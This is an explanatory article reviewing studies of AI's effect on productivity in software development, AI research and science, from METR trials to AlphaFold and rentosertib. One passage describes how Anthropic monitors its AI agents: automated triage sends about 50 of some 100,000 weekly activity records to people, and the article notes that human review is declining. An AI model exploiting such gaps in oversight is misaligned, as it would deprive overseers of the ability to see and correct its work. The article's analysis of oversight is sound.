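The best measurements come from software development, because programmers' tools record the time of almost every step. Researchers can see how much of a gain at one step carries over to the next. A developer saves a small set of changes as a commit. Finished changes go into a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. From time to time, the team publishes a release, a numbered version for people to use. Code review is roughly comparable to checking a proof, because reviewers should understand the code before they approve it.

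### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, between February and June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

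On average, the developers predicted that a task needing 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. It actually took them 119 minutes, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted about 61 minutes.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The AI also missed things the developers knew about their projects, because nobody had written them down.

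Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result, since AI might help much more with a new project or unfamiliar code. The models tested are also several generations out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The trial is still useful because it found that people who had used the tools for hours, on work they knew extremely well, were wrong about whether the tools had saved them time.

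### Developers who did not want to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside ten of the original ones. In February, METR (2026) published the results but warned against relying on them. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no change, so AI may not have affected how long either group took.

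The bigger problem was that the trial no longer included the work where AI helped most. More developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

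Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on each of seven two-hour tasks and half the time on each of three four-hour tasks.

All ten tasks: 26 hours without AI, 18.6 with it (28% less)

Only the seven: 14 hours without AI, 12.6 with it (10% less)

If the developer holds back the other three, the trial measures a saving of 10% when the true figure is 28%. Some selection of this kind probably affected the first trial too. A participant in that trial says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

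METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low for these reasons, and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour large gains, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. That would be useful, but it is far below what many developers report.

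Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. METR is now considering shorter trials with better pay, tasks that participants can't choose, and trials that assign each person to use AI for everything or nothing. The last option would stop people from holding back individual tasks but make it even harder to recruit anyone who depends on AI.

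### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

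The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But some of that increase would have happened anyway, or came from changes that affected everyone. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods give about 1.14 and 1.18, and the 1.18 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. He and colleagues think both methods understate an effect that grows over time.

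The gain built up slowly, from about 1.5 times three months after a developer started using AI to 2 times after nine months. Short trials could miss most of such an effect. However, developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the most productive people may have used AI more.

He and his colleagues say their figures are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average. The company placed no limit on spending for AI tools, had a lot of recent code and pushed everyone towards a public target. Pull requests rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. The developers in METR's first trial worked on old, large projects, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

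The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that colleagues merged stayed roughly level, going from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Both results are reassuring, but they don't measure whether the code will be hard to maintain in two years.

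The company's human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Suppose the company started with 100 pull requests and ten reviewers:

Before: 39 reviews with comments / 10 reviewers = 3.9 each

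After: 21% of 310 = 65 reviews with comments / 15 reviewers = 4.3 each

The company handled the extra code mainly by having people read less of it. Each reviewer gave detailed attention to about as many changes as before, while the number of pull requests that nobody commented on rose from 61 to 245. Some of these may have needed no comment, and most still got some kind of check, since automated reviews rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

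The company's rate of merging rose, but individual changes also took longer to merge. After the target came in, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 22% longer to go from first commit to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

Other organisations also seem to be reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Among pull requests with no trace of AI, about 80% were formally reviewed by someone other than the author, and this share has hardly changed since early 2024. The rate fell below 30% for contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. That fall is partly due to new projects entering the data; among projects active throughout, the rate was about 40%, down from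 roughly 50% before AI agents were in use. Ordinary AI-assisted pull requests were also reviewed less often, but that difference disappears after adjusting for how much each person contributed, so the decline is clearest among the heaviest users.

### From code to released software

A merged pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

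They estimated the combined effect of autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

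Developers using AI publish only 30% more releases, although MIT Sloan reports that they tell Demirer they can now do in minutes what used to take a day. That speedup may well be real for writing code.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that coding became 2.8 times faster, the path to a release became 1.3 times faster, and nothing else changed. If p is coding's original share of the path, then

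1.3 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8)

p = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/2.8) = 0.36

Coding would have been about 36% of the path. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and preparing the release, so even instant coding would make the whole path only 1.56 times faster. The same calculation for autocomplete alone, which raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, puts coding's share at 34%. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent because they use the same data and method.

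The 36% is only an illustration because the study counted outputs, while the formula uses durations. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits has not necessarily made each one 2.8 times faster, and may be working more hours or saving smaller changes. The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up only the coding and that a release contains as much as it did before. But AI agents help with some later steps too, and if releases have become larger, counting them understates the gain. Using lines of code instead of commits changes the result to 24%, and using pull requests changes it to 38%.

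Demirer and colleagues used a more flexible model than Amdahl's law, with an elasticity of substitution that measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, so their estimate implies that human effort is even harder to replace than under Amdahl's law.

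Their model has several stages. If one human stage stands in for everything after the commit, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

overall speed-up = ((1 − a) + a/s³)^(−1/3)

where s is the gain in coding and a is a weight. A weight of 0.57 makes a 2.8-fold gain in coding produce the observed 1.3. The table compares what further gains in coding would bring under each assumption.

| Gain in coding | Amdahl's law (0.5) | Elasticity of 0.25 |
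|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 10 times | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| No limit | 1.56 | 1.33 |

In the right-hand column, better coding tools have already produced nearly all the speedup they can. Further gains would have to come from faster review, testing and planning, or from leaving people out of those steps. The simplified version probably makes this limit look stricter than it is, but both columns suggest that AI companies gain little by improving only the step that is already fast.

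The gains shrink further once software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the researchers could not tell which. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only a few users.

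### How the AI companies measure their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI have given their researchers more AI assistance than almost anyone else has, and both now publish figures on it. The companies collect these figures themselves, and outsiders can't check most of them.

Anthropic has built an index of how much of its research and development Claude does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August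 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that it led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did not work fully autonomously in any area. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March.

These percentages are shares of work, so they don't measure how much faster the work goes. Suppose they were shares of working time. If people now spent no time on the 26% that Claude leads and nothing else had changed, the work would go 1.35 times faster. If they also finished the roughly 64% on which Claude collaborates in half the time, it would go about 2.4 times faster. The index is consistent with either figure, and both leave out time spent waiting for experiments to run.

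Anthropic has also said that it finds no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. But its *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as they could without AI.

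If the staff were right about the fourfold gain and the company's overall pace less than doubled, then by Amdahl's law the work they sped up originally took less than two-thirds of the time needed to develop a better model. Anthropic says human code review became one new bottleneck as engineers produced more code. Staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

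One of Anthropic's experiments also shows that AI can do a task very well while the project still needs more research. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the full-sized models that Anthropic uses.

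OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. They were also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power.

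The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. Making a short correction takes little time, but the researcher must first understand what the agent has been doing. If a researcher runs four agents and each needs help at an unpredictable moment, keeping track of them could take up much of the day.

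OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to rise less than these figures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Very little of the agents' output went to high-level planning. People still choose which ideas to pursue and which results to act on, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also performed worst at these choices.

Both companies are removing people from some routine steps. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed code change before it can be merged. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Mint reports that another automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and passes roughly 50 of them to people. The work therefore doesn't have to wait for people to read every record, but people see very little of what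 the agents do, and the company has to rely on the automated checks to pick the right 50.

### Why people report larger gains than researchers measure

Reported speed-ups of four times are larger than measured speed-ups, which are 1.5 times or less. Some of the difference comes from people misjudging their own time. To estimate a speed-up, a person has to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's first trial found that experienced developers do this badly. Some of them also said that working with AI took less effort, and people can easily mistake easier work for faster work.

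In May 2026 METR published a survey that asked AI users separately about their speed and the value of what they produced. METR treats such surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence about AI research. But METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, so its doubts about surveys do not mean it expects small effects.

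A person can also report a time saving correctly and still overstate the gain. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's code, which cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have been done otherwise, so the company gained a useful repair rather than four years of progress. When AI makes some tasks take very little time, people do more of them, and an average over everything they now do will show a very large speed-up.

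People also tend to measure the part of the work they can see. A developer who finishes a pull request in a third of the usual time does save time, but their estimate doesn't include any extra time the change waits for review or a colleague spends reviewing it.

The measured figures probably understate the gain. METR's second trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, and counts of releases miss improvements in what each release contains. The true effect on current projects therefore probably lies between the measured and the reported figures. For software, a gain well below the fourfold estimate seems more likely, because the studies that track work furthest along the path to users find the smallest effects. The effect on AI research is less certain, because no outsider has run a comparable study inside one of these companies.

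### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

Researchers would learn much more from a study that followed AI-assisted work from the laboratory to a finished product. For a few months, economists thought they had one. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He claimed that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

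Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work, and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from a public archive. Toner-Rodgers had already left the university. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy.

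The paper can't be used as evidence for or against AI speeding up science. People still cite its 44% figure to show that it does, sometimes from articles and reports that were published before MIT's announcement and never corrected. The paper is just as tempting to people who expect bottlenecks, because the gains it reports shrink from materials to patents to products, much as Demirer and colleagues found for software. No other study of comparable size measures how much of a gain at the design stage remains after a new material is made and tested.

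## How long AI findings take to reach laboratories and clinics

No study follows many AI-designed products to market, so the best evidence comes from tracing individual findings. Some are now old enough to trace, including predicted protein structures, a long list of possible crystals, two antibiotic candidates and a lung drug. People may have needed time to understand each finding, run experiments, wait for regulators, or find someone who trusted it enough to pay for the next step. Publications rarely record these delays separately, so any breakdown of the time is partly an estimate.

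### AlphaFold's protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It passed its first independent test in November 2020, in a contest whose organisers compared predictions with unpublished experimental structures. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins.

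Biologists soon used AlphaFold's predictions to solve other protein structures. Solving a structure from X-ray data is faster when researchers can start from the known structure of a similar protein. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no close relative in the public database than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. Researchers didn't need to know how AlphaFold reached its predictions, because they could check them against their own X-ray data.

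But the total number of experimental structures hardly changed. Some structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Predictions are also imperfect substitutes for experiments. One comparison that Hill and Stein cite found that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold positioned with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually gives a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

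Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report in *AI in Science* that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures. This seems to contradict Hill and Stein's flat total, but it compares AlphaFold users with other researchers, while Hill and Stein count the whole field's output. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but the most productive structural biologists were also the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, and matching may not fully remove that difference. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, had support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the analysis. Hill and Stein's flat total is better evidence of the whole field's pace.

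AlphaFold had a clearer effect on biologists who study what proteins do. Only 8% of the proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure before 2021. Hill and Stein estimate that research on the rest then rose by 16% to 25% relative to proteins with known structures, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. This is a shift in attention, so it doesn't prove that total research grew. Papers on protein function increased first, and papers on disease followed from about 2023.

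Hill and Stein found no increase through 2024 in published tests of candidate drugs on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted, although their estimate is noisy and companies keep many such tests private. By one estimate, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those, so many possible targets remain. Hill and Stein suggest that drug researchers first need evidence that a protein matters in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. Papers that build on AlphaFold are twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, according to Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, but these citations don't show that the work has led to treatments.

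Going from a protein's structure to an approved drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began with a structure released in July 2021 would usually finish between 2031 and 2036. The AIDS emergency made the process unusually quick for one HIV drug. Researchers published the structure of an important HIV protein in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug to block it six years later, in 1995.

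Google DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. Scientific American expects this to matter less than it might seem, because outside researchers have already reproduced and extended much of the work.

### GNoME's crystals

Merchant and Cubuk (2023) announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* that another DeepMind system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Their stability is calculated, so someone still has to make each crystal. Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies* reports that other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently. These are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't show how quickly chemists act on its suggestions, because the laboratories that made them were not following those suggestions.

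There is little later evidence. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's structures with a database of known crystals and identified 17 that chemists had recently made, but did not establish whether GNoME had prompted any of that work. *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME* (2026) is a clearer case of people acting on a prediction. The researchers found a possible magnetic material in GNoME's database, investigated it in the laboratory and published their paper a little over two years after GNoME's release.

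Chemists may have good reasons for ignoring most of the list of predicted crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for crystals that were novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. They picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each. Many predictions also put very similar metals in separate, orderly positions. The calculations favour this arrangement because they assume a temperature of absolute zero, but such metals usually mix at random at the temperatures where chemists make crystals. About 42,000 of the roughly 385,000 entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which are impractical for most purposes.

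DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by its claims and that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) partly supports both sides. In a public sample of 5,000 GNoME crystals, 77% had the same proportions of elements as some known crystal, but fewer than 4% used a combination of elements found in crystals reported since 1980. Whether new combinations in familiar proportions count as discoveries depends on whether they do anything useful, and chemists have tested very few of them.

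Robots could make the testing faster. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, ran for 17 days in 2023, and its developers first reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Critics objected that some were already known and that the X-ray measurements did not clearly identify others. According to Helix (2026), the developers answered that by "new" they had meant missing from their own databases. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty in a formal correction, *Author Correction*. It took people more than two years to settle what the robots had made. According to the corrected figures in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), 36 of 40 reported successes hold up and four are inconclusive.

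At A-Lab's corrected rate of about two compounds a day, one such laboratory would need

380,000 / (36/17) = 179,000 days

or about 490 years, to make all of GNoME's stable crystals. Nobody would want to, so somebody has to choose. For GNoME, the delay so far consists mainly of choosing and making the crystals, and regulators have had no part in it.

### Halicin and abaucin

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to rank thousands of existing drugs and drug candidates. One high-ranking compound, which they named halicin, had been studied by others as a diabetes treatment. It killed many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist other antibiotics, and treated infections in mice.

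Some of the same researchers reported abaucin in 2023. Their network had helped them choose 240 molecules to test against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes dangerous hospital infections. Nine worked, and abaucin was the most interesting because it had little effect on most other bacteria. It also controlled wound infections in mice.

Neither compound appears to have entered human trials as an antibiotic, more than six years after the first paper and more than three after the second. Both papers proposed how the compound kills bacteria, so a lack of understanding is probably not the reason. After a compound works in mice, researchers still have to improve the molecule and run long safety studies, and many compounds fail at that stage regardless of how they were found.

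Money is a particular problem for antibiotics because doctors keep new ones in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant, which leaves their makers with few sales. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. AI makes candidates cheaper to find but doesn't increase sales. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the wait for halicin and abaucin is due to money and how much to chemistry.

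### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the drug. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the company identified the protein at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030.

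In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that by the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. The trial is encouraging but weak evidence of benefit, because each group had only about 18 people and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years.

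The final trial, which the company announced in July 2026, will treat 320 patients for a year. The plan makes it possible to divide the whole path, using the 18 months from target to drug candidate that the company reported and Hebenstreit and colleagues cite:

| Stage | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | 18 | 14% |
| Candidate to start of final trial | 61 | 47% |
| Final trial, to first results | 41 | 32% |
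| Application and approval | 9 | 7% |
| Total | 129 | 100% |

Estimates of how long the first stage takes without AI range from 2.5 years, the company's own figure, to six years. By these estimates, AI made the first stage 1.7 to 4 times faster, but the whole path only 1.1 to 1.4 times faster. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that once there is a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

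Regulators would directly account for only about six months, although their rules also determine how much testing comes first. Most of the final trial will be spent finding patients, and the company expects to enrol the last one in November 2028, 28 months after the announcement. Using more hospitals could speed up enrolment at a higher cost, but each patient must still take the drug for 52 weeks.

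Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico took the drug straight to the final stage of trials in China, skipping the larger mid-stage trial that would often come first, while preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Skipping that trial saves time if the drug works but wastes several years on a large final-stage trial if it doesn't.

Researchers are going ahead with the drug's final trial without waiting for a fuller explanation of how it works. They will measure proteins in the patients during the trial to learn more.

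### Google's co-scientist

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known test came from José Penadés and Tiago Costa, who study bacteria at Imperial College London. They had spent about ten years investigating how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that these pieces take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria and use them to get into new hosts. The researchers described the problem to the system, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer.

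Many reports compared the two days with the ten years, but in March 2025 New Scientist pointed out that the system had been given the team's 2023 paper, which showed that this DNA steals viral tails. At the time, the researchers assumed that the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. They had yet to work out that it also picks up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces.

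The system was still useful, because the researchers had read the same papers and missed that step for some time. But the ten years included the experiments that produced much of the material the system used, as well as those that confirmed the answer. Without the earlier experiments, the system would have had less to work from, and without the confirming ones, its hypothesis would have been one plausible idea among several. It would be fairer to compare the system's time with the time the team spent puzzling over the evidence, but nobody has reported how long that was.

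The journal Cell published the team's experiments in 2025. Nature published a paper on the co-scientist in 2026, together with one on Robin, a similar system from the non-profit FutureHouse that has identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Blekhman points out that both systems save time on reading and forming hypotheses, which isn't the slow part of most biomedical projects. A commenter on his essay adds that the laboratory testing Robin's idea replaced the suggested cells and materials with ones it could get faster.

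### Where the time went

In the table, "independent test" means any test that doesn't rely on the AI system, even if the same team ran it.

| Finding | Machine output | First independent test | First practical use | Largest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's structures | 2020, public in July 2021 | November 2020 | Soon after release, in solving other structures | For drugs, experiments on what each protein does |
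| GNoME's crystals | November 2023 | By November 2023, for 736 crystals | None known | Choosing and making them |
| A-Lab's compounds | 2023 | X-ray measurements in 2023, corrected in 2026 | None known | Agreeing on what the robots had made |
| Halicin | 2020 | 2020, in bacteria and mice | None | Drug development and money |
| Abaucin | 2023 | 2023, in bacteria and mice | None | Drug development and money |
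| Rentosertib | Target in 2019, drug by about 2021 | Patient trial published in 2025 | 2030 at the earliest | Clinical trials |
| Co-scientist's hypothesis | 2025 | Experiments the team had already done | None known | None, since the answer came first |

These delays come more from physical tests and institutions than from slow understanding. A-Lab is the main exception, because the compounds already existed and people spent two years arguing over what they were.

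AlphaFold is harder to classify because understanding and testing often happen at the same time in biology. Drug researchers may be waiting because nobody understands what the newly predicted proteins do, which resembles the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But biologists have to learn what these proteins do from experiments, and a better explanation of AlphaFold's output would not replace those experiments.

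Laboratories can shorten some institutional delays by spending money. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company saved much of the time by keeping its own animals, getting its test protocols approved in advance and having veterinarians on standby. Other laboratories could do the same for early tests, which are held up by approvals and deliveries. This approach would help much less with a trial in which patients must take a drug for a year.

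### AI guidance at the bench

AI might also shorten the experiments by guiding the people who do them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far. It studied beginners because its purpose was to find out whether language models help untrained people acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either only the internet or the internet plus leading AI models. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

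Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore moderately reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it, though an increase is more likely. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The difference between the groups was clearest in the cell-growing task, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner.

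The AI helped people start tasks more than it helped them finish. It gave workable instructions for routine steps but often made mistakes where a task needed exact technical details. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which may be because video shows tacit skills that written instructions leave out. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

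The trial used models from mid-2025, more than a year ago, and newer ones might do considerably better. Participants mostly typed questions and uploaded photographs, without the real-time advice that Davidson and Hadshar imagine. The trial is therefore weak evidence about that kind of help, and even weaker evidence about experienced researchers, who make different mistakes.

### How quickly researchers take up AI tools

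Researchers have taken up AI tools much faster than AI findings have reached patients. The publisher Wiley surveyed about 2,400 researchers in 2025, and 84% said they used AI, up from 57% a year earlier. Only 62% used it for research or publishing tasks. Another publisher, Elsevier, surveyed about 3,200 researchers that year and found that 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37%. The gap between 84% and 58% probably comes largely from differences in the questions and samples. People interested in AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

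The text of papers can show how much researchers use language models without relying on their own reports. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched about a million papers for words that language models favour. By September 2024, models had altered up to 22% of the text in computer science papers, compared with at most 9% in mathematics papers and in the Nature group of journals. In biomedicine, Kobak and colleagues estimated that researchers had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. Both studies' figures are now old, and they measure help with writing, which doesn't require laboratory work or regulatory approval.

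Whether researchers adopt a specialised tool can depend on whether they have an alternative. Among the X-ray structures for which structural biologists named their starting model, more than half used an AlphaFold prediction by early 2024 if the protein had no close relative, but only about 10% did if it had one. In 2024, about 2% of the protein papers that Hill and Stein examined cited AlphaFold. That is a high share for one tool, and probably an undercount, since many users don't cite it. Google DeepMind (2025) says that more than 200,000 papers have used elements of AlphaFold in their methods, a much broader measure that includes indirect influence.

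Medical findings usually take far longer to reach patients. The usual figure is 17 years from research to practice. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found that several studies had arrived at about 17 years by measuring different periods. Some began with a grant and others with a publication, and some ended with a guideline while others ended when doctors widely used the treatment. An average also hides large differences between treatments and usually leaves out findings that never reached patients. Some of the lag is needed to find out whether a treatment is safe.

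Rentosertib's planned path of under 11 years isn't directly comparable with the 17-year average because the two figures have different end points. The company's plan stops at approval, and doctors may take years to adopt a drug after that. The plan also assumes that every remaining step succeeds on schedule, whereas the 17-year average comes from treatments that had already come into use.
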